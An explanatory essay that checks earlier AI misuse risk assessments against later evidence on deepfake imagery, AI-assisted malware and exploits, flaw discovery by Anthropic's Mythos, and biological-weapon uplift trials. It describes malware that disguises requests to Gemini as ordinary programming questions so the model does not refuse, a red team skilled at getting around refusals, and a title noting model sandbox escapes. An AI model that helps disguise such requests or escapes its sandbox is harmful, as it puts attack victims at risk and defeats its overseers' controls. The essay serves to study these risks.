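Legislators have mostly targeted the people who share images and the platforms that carry them. In 2022, California and Virginia had laws against distributing deepfakes, but there was no federal law. By 2025, all 50 states had outlawed sharing real sexual images without consent. The federal Take It Down Act, passed that year, also covered AI-made images and required platforms to remove reported ones. But the Harvard Gazette reported in January 2026 that it was still unclear what US law allowed when an image only looked real, and who was responsible for it.

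The new rules visibly affected distribution. In 2025 Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Kapoor and colleagues had considered this kind of intervention feasible. The ban made such models harder to find, but people had already copied many of Civitai's models to the archive site to escape moderation. It is not known whether the laws have reduced the number of victims. The record on child abuse imagery is discouraging, because reports of AI-made material multiplied even though criminal law had long punished such imagery severely.

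### Who saw it coming

OpenAI was right that harassment and exploitation were among the main dangers, and its warning about imitators also proved correct. Its decision to allow realistic faces, against its testers' advice, does not seem to have led to widespread sexual misuse of DALL-E 2, though nobody outside the company could check this thoroughly. Kapoor and colleagues' verdict also held up, but it was easier to reach because they wrote 18 months after Stable Diffusion's release and could cite real cases.

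Mostaque's argument comparing image generators to Photoshop was wrong when he made it. OpenAI had already explained why a generator was easier to use, and Stable Diffusion users were already making sexual fakes. Stability AI's reliance on a license and a removable filter was also wrong at the time, for the same reason. Mostaque's claim that such images were coming anyway is undecided. Casper and colleagues agreed that abusive generators were probably inevitable, but "not this soon", and argued that a delay would have given lawmakers and safety researchers time to prepare.

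Some assessors concentrated on politics. Google's *Imagen Editor and EditBench* (2022) singled out convincing misinformation as a risk of editing photos with AI, giving the example of a picture of a politician altered to include illegal drugs. Olson knew that users could switch off Stable Diffusion's filter for sexual scenes, but ended her column by warning of misinformation, online scams "or something else entirely". Even DALL-E 2's protections worked best for famous people, because a filter that blocks names can't list every private person, such as a schoolgirl.

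Evidence against this emphasis was already available. The law professor Danielle Citron told the Post in 2022 that experts had first warned about deepfakes in politics, but people had mainly used them to make pornography of women without their consent. Casper and colleagues suggested that the warnings focused on politics because people with political power had the most to fear from fake news, while police told victims of sexual fakes to "go offline".

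But distraction explains only part of what went wrong. Like OpenAI, the digital forensics expert Hany Farid put sexual images first. His article *Text-to-image AI is a powerful, easy technology for making art — and fakes* (2022) listed non-consensual pornography ahead of fraud and disinformation among the misuses that generators could make worse. Stability AI had also thought about sexual images, since it included a filter for them, but it let users decide whether to keep the filter on, including those most likely to turn it off.

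## Code-writing models, malware and software flaws

Malware is software written to spy on a computer, damage it or hold its files for ransom. Unlike a fake image, it does no harm until it gets past any antivirus software and runs on the victim's machine. It often gets in through a flaw in a program the victim already uses. A model that writes code could help an attacker write the malware or find the flaw. Attackers could already do both without AI, by adapting older malware and using free tools that search for flaws automatically.

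### OpenAI's tests of Codex

OpenAI made Codex by training language models on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, where programmers share their work. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that Codex solved 28.8 percent of 164 short programming problems on the first try, while GPT-3 solved none. Misuse was a practical question because a version of Codex ran GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. The researchers concluded that Codex models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development".

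In tests, Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs. It was also poor at writing the text that attackers enter into websites to make a database run their commands. But it easily wrote code to encrypt all the files in a folder, which both ransomware and ordinary backup software do. It was worse at finding flaws than even rudimentary static analysis tools, which check code for known mistakes without running it. It had no advantage over ordinary language models for phishing.

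The researchers also found that Codex rarely recommended dangerous packages (ready-made components that programmers download). But if a programmer began typing the misspelled name of a fake package that had once been online, Codex completed the misspelling. As with GPT-3, OpenAI consulted threat analysts and monitored forums. Forum users were keen to automate coding, mostly with freely available models, but OpenAI saw nobody mention using language models to develop malware.

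This assessment compared Codex with a clear baseline, the tools attackers already had. Codex was best at "boilerplate", routine code that takes an experienced programmer little thought. A skilled attacker gains little from that, but a beginner gains more because they can't write such code themselves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues described no experiments comparing novices with and without Codex.

Their conclusion is plausible anyway, because Codex handled long tasks badly. Each extra step in a task's description divided Codex's success rate by two or three. If Codex got a one-step program right half the time, it would get a five-step program right only about 0.6 to 3 percent of the time. Malware that has to get into a computer, avoid notice and send out stolen files usually needs far more than five steps.

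Repeated attempts helped Codex a good deal. With 100 attempts at each problem, it produced at least one working answer for 70.2 percent of the problems. On one example problem, only 0.5 percent of its attempts succeeded, which gives about a 39 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). But the researchers had written tests to identify correct answers. A beginner with 100 versions of a malicious program would have to work out which, if any, worked.

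The researchers limited their conclusion to the models' "current level of capability" and expected it to change with more powerful ones. They made two forecasts specific enough to check. One was that better models might help attackers make "polymorphic" malware, which keeps changing its code while doing the same thing. A model can write the same program in many different ways, and antivirus software often recognizes malware by comparing files with known samples. OpenAI thought it could manage this threat in the near term by limiting how much people used its models and monitoring for abuse, but warned that these controls might not be enough for more capable models.

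Chen, Tworek and colleagues' other forecast was that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding flaws that depend on what a program is for. For example, a website might check passwords correctly but let any customer open any other customer's bills. Static analysis tools tend to miss such flaws because each line of code looks fine by itself.

### Malware that consults a model

Malware of roughly the kind OpenAI described now exists. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report on hackers' use of AI, covered a program that the group calls HONESTCUE and first saw in September 2025. Once on a victim's computer, HONESTCUE sends a request to Google's Gemini model, receives a piece of code and runs it. Antivirus software that inspects the original file cannot find this code, because the file doesn't contain it yet. The request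 looks like an ordinary programming question, with little in it to make the model refuse. Google's researchers suspected that one person or a small group with limited technical skill was still testing the idea.

Another family, PROMPTFLUX, uses Gemini to change its own code, which is very close to OpenAI's forecast. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) added PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones. It sends a description of the screen to a model, which returns an instruction about where to tap next. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in Google's official store.

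Hackers have also used models in a simpler way, to write code before an attack, so the malware doesn't need to connect to a model while it runs. Google found that malware used against Ukrainian organizations by suspected Russian groups contained large amounts of useless code, which a model had apparently written to hide the harmful part. In one program, the useless code checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

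The forecast about self-varying malware was therefore right in direction, but such malware seems to have had little effect so far. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not seen these experiments transform the threat, and in May it still described much of the work as experimental. OpenAI's proposed controls have had mixed success. Malware that depends on a hosted model stops working properly if the model's developer closes the account, as Google did. However, PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its access keys remotely, other hackers pool many accounts to hide their activity, and closing an account does not affect filler code that a model has already written.

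OpenAI's judgment about malware was right for Codex but no longer holds. By late 2025, an Iranian state-backed group was using Gemini to write and debug malicious tools. That group was already skilled, so its use of Gemini is weak evidence about beginners. Better evidence comes from the HONESTCUE malware, whose makers appear unsophisticated, and from Google's assessment that AI services on criminal forums can help people with little skill or money. Neither compares novices with and without a model, so nobody knows how much models have lowered the barrier to making malware.

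### Google's February statement and the May zero-day

Google said in a February report that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence operators achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". That statement didn't cover ordinary criminals. Much further down, Google said that financially motivated hackers "have not yet made breakthroughs in developing AI tooling". This is a narrower claim, because criminals can benefit from a model somebody else made without developing any AI tools themselves.

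Less than three months later, on May 11, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first case of hackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw before those who could fix it know about it. Well-known criminal groups had planned a mass attack together. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. Two-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone.

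Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it didn't think the model was Gemini. The script was documented more thoroughly than human criminals usually document their work, with long, textbook-style explanations and neat help menus. It also contained a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

These clues are better evidence about who wrote the script than about who found the flaw. A criminal could have found the flaw by hand and then asked a model for tidy code. But the type of flaw is some evidence that a model found it. The software's developer had built in an exception that trusted certain users without the second check, which contradicted the check's purpose. Google noted that traditional scanners are designed to catch crashes and unsafe inputs, while advanced models are good at spotting contradictions like this. Chen,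 Tworek and colleagues had expected capable models to find this broad type of mistake.

The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. This limited its use less than it might seem, because two-factor authentication exists mainly to protect people whose passwords have been stolen. Criminals who hold stolen passwords in bulk could have used the exploit to get into this tool with many that were previously useless to them.

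Google told the software's makers about the flaw and wrote that its discovery "may have prevented its use". The case therefore has no known victims, and nobody can tell how much damage the plan would have caused. Google also did not name the tool or the criminals, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. The case is good evidence that criminals wanted to use AI in this way and probably could, but it doesn't show that AI had increased the harm from cybercrime.

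Google's February statement held up at least until May for the groups it named. By then, North Korean hackers were sending a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them, and Google thought they could hardly have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI. Others had given a model a library of more than 85,000 past flaws so that it would examine code more like an expert. A suspected Chinese group had also begun using AI agents against a Japanese technology company. Google described all this as a maturing threat and did not call it a breakthrough. But the February statement is hard to refute because it gives no measure for "fundamentally alter."

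The narrower remark about criminals is harder to judge. The May case doesn't strictly contradict it, because the criminals may have used an ordinary commercial model. But as reassurance about what criminals could do with AI, it was out of date within a few months. A company defending itself against ransomware in February would have learned little from the summary, which left out the attackers most likely to target the company.

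### Why finding flaws looked low-risk in 2024

Two years before the zero-day, Kapoor and colleagues assessed how much open-weight models added to the risk that attackers would find software flaws automatically. They rated this marginal risk as low and treated malware as a separate problem that needed its own analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues started from a long-standing disadvantage for defenders, who have to deal with every flaw while an attacker needs only one. Skilled attackers already used automated tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders used the same tools and also had layered security, so an attacker who got past one layer would meet another. Many companies paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who reported flaws instead of exploiting them. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully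 automated the search for flaws with an open model.

They also doubted that keeping models hosted would help much. A company that hosts a model can see when users ask it to find flaws, but a security engineer checking her employer's website asks much the same questions as a thief. AI was already helping defenders. Researchers had used language models to help a widely used fuzzer test more code, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files did.

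The low rating depended on three assumptions, which the researchers stated openly:

- Defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws.
- Defenders would invest in using those tools to improve their security.
- The balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved.

The rating seems to have been right for the models of early 2024. Google, which tracks hackers closely, did not attribute a zero-day exploit to AI until more than two years later. But each of the assumptions could stop being true as models improve.

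### Access to the best tools

Anthropic made the first assumption true for one important model by restricting who could use it. On April 7, 2026, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies and open-source developers access to its new model, Mythos, so they could look for flaws in critical software. A Fortune item carried in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that Anthropic had delayed a wider rollout because it was concerned about misuse.

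Access has widened since then. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another of its security programs and created three levels of access. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that in November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which was better at finding flaws.

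Defenders got a head start with Mythos because its developer chose to give them one. A developer with different priorities could have sold the model to everyone on the first day. Attackers can still gain while defenders have a head start. Google reported the criminals' zero-day only five weeks after Glasswing began. The criminals needed only a model that could find one useful flaw, even if better models existed. Google did not establish whether the model they used was open or hosted.

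### More reports than repairs

Defenders have invested in finding flaws, but fixing them has gone more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported on a review by the security company VulnCheck, which counted only 217 fixes in seven months despite thousands of reports. The review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gave a total of 37,966 findings.

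That comparison exaggerates the gap. The larger number counts everything the model flagged, and outside reviewers had checked only about a sixth of it, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explained. The figures for November 2 were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model flagged | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outsiders | 6,376 |
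| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The fixes amount to 0.6 percent of everything the model flagged but 4.3 percent of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed, and developers can't fix flaws they don't know about. The count covers only the open-source projects that Anthropic reported to directly. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, noted that the count excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products.

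By November 30, Anthropic had confirmed 629 fixes, about 12 percent of the 5,087 disclosed flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). VulnCheck had counted only 15 new fixes between September and early November, so the rise of more than 400 in the following four weeks probably reflects better record-keeping as well as new repairs.

Checking the reports also takes time. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic withdrew. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data between computers, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. False reports leave maintainers less time for real ones, and a model can produce reports much faster than people can read them.

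*Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, which manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, noted that software makers were fixing more flaws in each release but not issuing releases more often. The people who write updates may therefore struggle to keep up while an office's computer staff install the same number as before.

Keeping a software flaw secret while it is repaired protects users less when attackers have models that can find the same flaw. Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately and waits for a set period before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened that period from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The company plans to introduce the 30-day period in January 2027. But a volunteer maintaining the software who could not repair a flaw in 90 days may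 not manage it in 30, and publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers find it.

### A steady share of a doubled total

Loupia (2026) reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new software flaws by mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of them with AI's help. Anthropic's share was 442 flaws, or about half a percent.

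The proportion that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent, according to VulnCheck figures in KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). This sounds reassuring, but a percentage can stay level while the harm grows. If N is the number of recorded flaws and s is the share that attackers exploit, the number of exploited flaws is:

E = s × N

If 1.4 percent of flaws are exploited, the 48,150 flaws in 2025 would include about 670 exploited ones, and the 100,222 by November 13, 2026, would include about 1,400. Someone protecting a hospital's computers would face about twice as many exploited flaws, even though the chance that any particular flaw is exploited has not changed.

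That calculation is a better guide to the proportion than to the actual number. VulnCheck (2026) put the exploited share for 2025 at 1 percent. If the two percentages were strictly comparable, the number of exploited flaws would have almost tripled. Direct counts suggest slower growth and smaller totals. VulnCheck identified nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several catalogs, counted 674 in the first eight months.

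Google's own study came close to the simple calculation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing*, reported that Google had found that exploitation grew by almost 100 percent. Additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose less, by 45 percent compared with 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

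| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws, by one public count | 48,150 | 97,664 by November 14 |
| Additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws | 224 | 324 by November 27 |
| Median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation | 120 days | 80 days (first half) |
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 28.93% | 23.43% (first half) |

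Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones. More organizations can now register flaws in the public catalog, so part of the increase comes from more thorough recording. The steady 1.4 percent share of recorded flaws that are exploited is therefore less reassuring, because if many of the additional entries are minor flaws that nobody would have registered in 2025, attackers must be exploiting a larger share of the rest.

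The count for 2026 is also incomplete, because attackers take time to exploit new flaws. Zero Day Clock recorded 57,883 new flaws in the first eight months of the year, so about 40,000 must have appeared in the ten or eleven weeks after that. In mid-November, all of those were less than 80 days old. If attackers kept to their pace from the first half of the year, they had by then exploited at most half of the flaws from those weeks that they will eventually exploit.

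These figures don't show how much of the growth in attacks comes from AI. Attackers might exploit more flaws because more are published, or because ransomware pays well. AI may still be an indirect cause if it accounts for most of the newly published flaws.

### The case that defenders gain more

VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, who wrote the critical review of Glasswing, argued that advanced models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before its makers do (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). He had traced 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them. That is 1.3 percent, about the same as for flaws in general, according to Joos (2026) in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*.

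The low share is more impressive because many of these flaws were serious. Markovic (2026) reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the AI-discovered flaws in Google's study would let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's computer. One would expect attackers to exploit such flaws more often than average, but they did not, perhaps because defenders had found them first and had a fix ready before publication.

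But Garrity's sample includes only flaws that somebody reported. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret, so it is counted only if a defender later discovers it and recognizes that AI was involved. Google could do so in May partly because the criminals had left the model's chatty explanations in their script. The 1.3 percent figure therefore shows that reporting flaws found with AI has not caused a wave of attacks, but it is weak evidence of how many flaws attackers find for themselves.

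The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day the flaws were published is better evidence on that point, because it includes cases in which attackers may have known about a flaw first. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* reported that this share fell from 28.93 percent to 23.43 percent. If AI were mainly helping attackers find secret flaws, the share should have risen. It could still rise later, since some secret flaws stay undiscovered for a long time.

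Defenders also have an advantage because they can examine a program before anyone uses it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud expects AI checks to become a routine part of writing software, which would eventually make code harder to exploit than ever. But in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), he also warned of a "critical window of risk" before then, while companies are still using AI to strengthen existing software.

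VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) supports this warning. The typical delay between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in 2026. An office that takes 100 days to install a fix would have been in time for more than half of the exploited flaws in 2025, but fewer than half in 2026. However, the fastest attacks did not become more common. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, a number VulnCheck described as steady even though the number of published flaws had jumped.

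The benefits of AI are therefore likely to be uneven. A phone that updates itself overnight gets the fixes almost at once, but a small charity's website may run on old software for months. About a third of the flaws that attackers exploited in early 2026 were in content management systems, the programs behind many such sites. Until someone installs the fix, the site is exposed to attackers, who can read about the flaw on the day it is published.

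Kapoor and colleagues' low risk rating held up for the open models of early 2024, but it is unclear whether it still holds for later models. Defenders did keep better access to Mythos and did invest in searching for flaws, but they are not yet repairing flaws as fast as they find them. The evidence on whether the balance has shifted toward attack or defense is mixed. Attackers found fewer of the flaws they exploited before defenders did, but they were quicker to exploit the flaws that defenders had published.

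## Language models and biological weapons

Terrorists have seldom used biological weapons, which spread disease-causing organisms or toxins. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), cited a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Only 36 of them involved a biological weapon, and the typical one killed nobody. This is partly because such weapons are hard to make and use. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to use botulinum toxin but failed because it did not understand the bacterium that makes it. People worry that a language model could supply this kind of missing knowledge.

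Matthew Walsh (2024) noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that nobody had reported a case of biological misuse involving AI. Without victims to count, as there are for fraud and fake images, researchers have judged marginal risk using forecasts and experiments with harmless stand-ins. The usual baseline is what a person can find on the internet without a model.

### Attack plans with and without a chatbot

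RAND set up 12 teams of three researchers to act as attackers. It aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone used to language models. One of the four scenarios involved a cult that wanted a global catastrophe. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023, which RAND did not name. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

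Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They discussed their disagreements over two days and then scored again. RAND combined a plan's biological score B and operational score O into a single measure of viability, the geometric mean:

V = √(B × O)

This penalizes lopsided plans. Scores of 1 and 9 have an ordinary average of 5, but they give a viability of only 3.

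Plans written using only the internet scored 3.52 on average, and plans written with a model's help scored 3.30. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance 64 percent of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest score rated "satisfactory." One of the models refused so many questions that its teams mostly went back to Google. The other answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers.

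RAND also gave one scenario to three extra teams, all with a model. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third was skilled at getting around models' refusals and got the highest score, 5.24, though its plan skipped the two-day discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the score to the team's careful reading of academic papers, not to the model, and concluded that the choice of people mattered more than access to a model.

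That variation between teams makes the main result weak evidence of safety. The published scores imply a 95 percent range for the models' effect on plan scores, from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A model that improved plans by half a point could easily have produced the same result. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they needed more teams and had not measured how far the models were from being useful, but they still wrote that language models "do not substantially increase the risks" of attack planning. The finding that two guarded models from 2023 gave no detectable help has held up, but a study of 12 teams could not establish that the help was small.

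### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI published a larger study the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The study recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version.

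Each participant answered five written questions, one for each stage of an attack from idea to release. Each question concerned a different organism or process, so nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

With GPT-4, the biologists' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness, which measured whether an answer included the necessary details, rose by 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 for students. OpenAI suspected that part of the gain in completeness came from GPT-4's tendency to write long answers. People with GPT-4 worked no faster. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

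An argument followed about the phrase "statistically significant". OpenAI had compared the groups on five measures, for five tasks, at two levels of experience, which makes 50 comparisons. If each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Correcting for all 50 would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. In groups of 25, only a very large effect could pass it.

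Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the correction for multiple comparisons is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear question. OpenAI was clearly asking whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the study that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested nothing else.

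Marcus's other statistical arguments are weaker. On one task, 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 without it, which Marcus described as a fourfold increase. But if GPT-4 had no effect, chance alone would put at least four of those five high scorers in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time. Marcus also pointed out that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this with five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to include stronger biologists could have done better on every one.

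The scoring could also hide an effect. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer. This makes sense for predicting success, since a failed first step ruins the rest. But Walsh noted that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. No one knew, either, whether a score of 8 out of 10, OpenAI's level of concern, corresponded to any real danger.

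OpenAI recognized much of this, writing that standard statistics guard mainly against false positives, while in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. But its phrase "at most" was still too reassuring, because 0.88 points was the best estimate of GPT-4's help to biologists, and in a study this small the true figure could well have been higher.

By the end of 2024, skepticism that AI added to biological risk was common. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that existing research did not support the widespread worries about it. This was a fair description of the published studies, but it depended on what AI models could do at the time, which changed within months.

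### A virology test falls five years early

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The questions are hard even for experts, who correctly answered 21.1 percent of those that do not require an image.

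The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* used this test in a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. When asked to suppose that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5 percent. The general forecasters gave similar answers.

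Most of the experts surveyed thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

TIME reported the survey under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely". The arithmetic is right, but the experts had answered a hypothetical question. An expert who expected AI to pass the test after 2030 had to imagine AI advancing much faster in general to pass it by early 2026, so the risk estimate may have reflected the dangers of that faster progress. Once a model has passed, one could conclude either that the risk has risen fivefold or that the test was a poorer sign of danger than it had seemed.

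Later answers fit the second reaction better. After August 2025, when o3 had already passed the test, the institute asked a new panel of 77 people almost the same question, and their median estimate was again 0.3 percent. Because the panel was new, this does not show that anyone changed their mind, but the test does not seem to have led experts to settle on a higher estimate of the risk.

Other written tests gave less clear evidence on whether AI had matched experts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports two results from August 2025. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, every model tested beat the human average of 40 percent. On 108 questions about mistakes planted in published laboratory protocols, every model scored below the 42 percent median of 19 scientists with doctorates.

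### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Written tests could not show whether a model helps someone do laboratory work by hand. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomized trial to find out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, helped fund the trial. The researchers consulted the Forum, but it had no authority over the design.

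The 153 participants spent four hours every weekday at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. All could search the internet and watch videos, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups.

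Participants had to complete three core tasks that represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive and multiplying, assembling specified pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless laboratory virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

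Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel of 77 forecasters to predict these figures while the results were still secret. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

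| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mostly because they overestimated how many beginners would succeed without a model, putting the share at nearly a third. They predicted a smaller proportional increase from AI than the superforecasters, who expected it to double the success rate.

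### How large an effect the trial could miss

The forecasters were wrong about the result, but the trial does not show that models gave no help. With so few successes in either group, only a large effect would have stood out. A standard formula gives the number of people n that each group needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

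The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent limit on false positives, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. For a rise from 6.6 to 22 percent, the formula gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.062 + 0.172) / 0.154² ≈ 77

That is almost exactly the size of the groups. The trial could therefore reliably detect a rise only if models more than tripled the success rate, to roughly 22 percent. The trial used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and lowers this threshold to about 20 percent.

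Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates when they planned the trial. They assumed that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4 percent with a model. Using the actual results, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 percent.

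The same numbers are quite strong evidence against a very large effect. The median forecaster predicted a 27 percent success rate with models. If that had been the true rate, about 21 of the 77 people should have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer succeeding would have been far below 1 in 100,000. The trial therefore rules out the forecast, but models may still have nearly doubled a beginner's small chance of success.

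The secondary results suggest that the models helped modestly. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of people succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). This comparison excludes everyone who gave up, and the researchers ran many comparisons, so it warrants some of the caution that OpenAI applied to its own comparisons. People with models also finished the cell task about six days sooner.

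The results for partial progress were more consistent. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached every step except the last step of the DNA task. After the trial, they pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best single estimate of uplift from the trial, although its range includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit.

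### Why the tests and the laboratory disagreed

Experts underestimated models in the first survey and overestimated them in the second. This was possible because the surveys asked about different things, and the first does not readily lead to the second. A specialist who writes a virology test question has already noticed what matters and described it in the right terms. Similarly, a model can easily answer a baker who asks why a dough that was too wet and rose for three hours in a hot kitchen has collapsed. Someone baking for the first time sees a flat loaf and may not mention the temperature, because they don't know it matters.

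In the trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners could not tell that they were wrong. People with models placed their first order for materials sooner than people without them, but those orders were no more likely to be correct. Forty percent of the people with models never showed a model a picture of their work. Heavier users did no better in the cell task than light users. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by copying someone than by reading. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them grew more confident that a model would have been useful.

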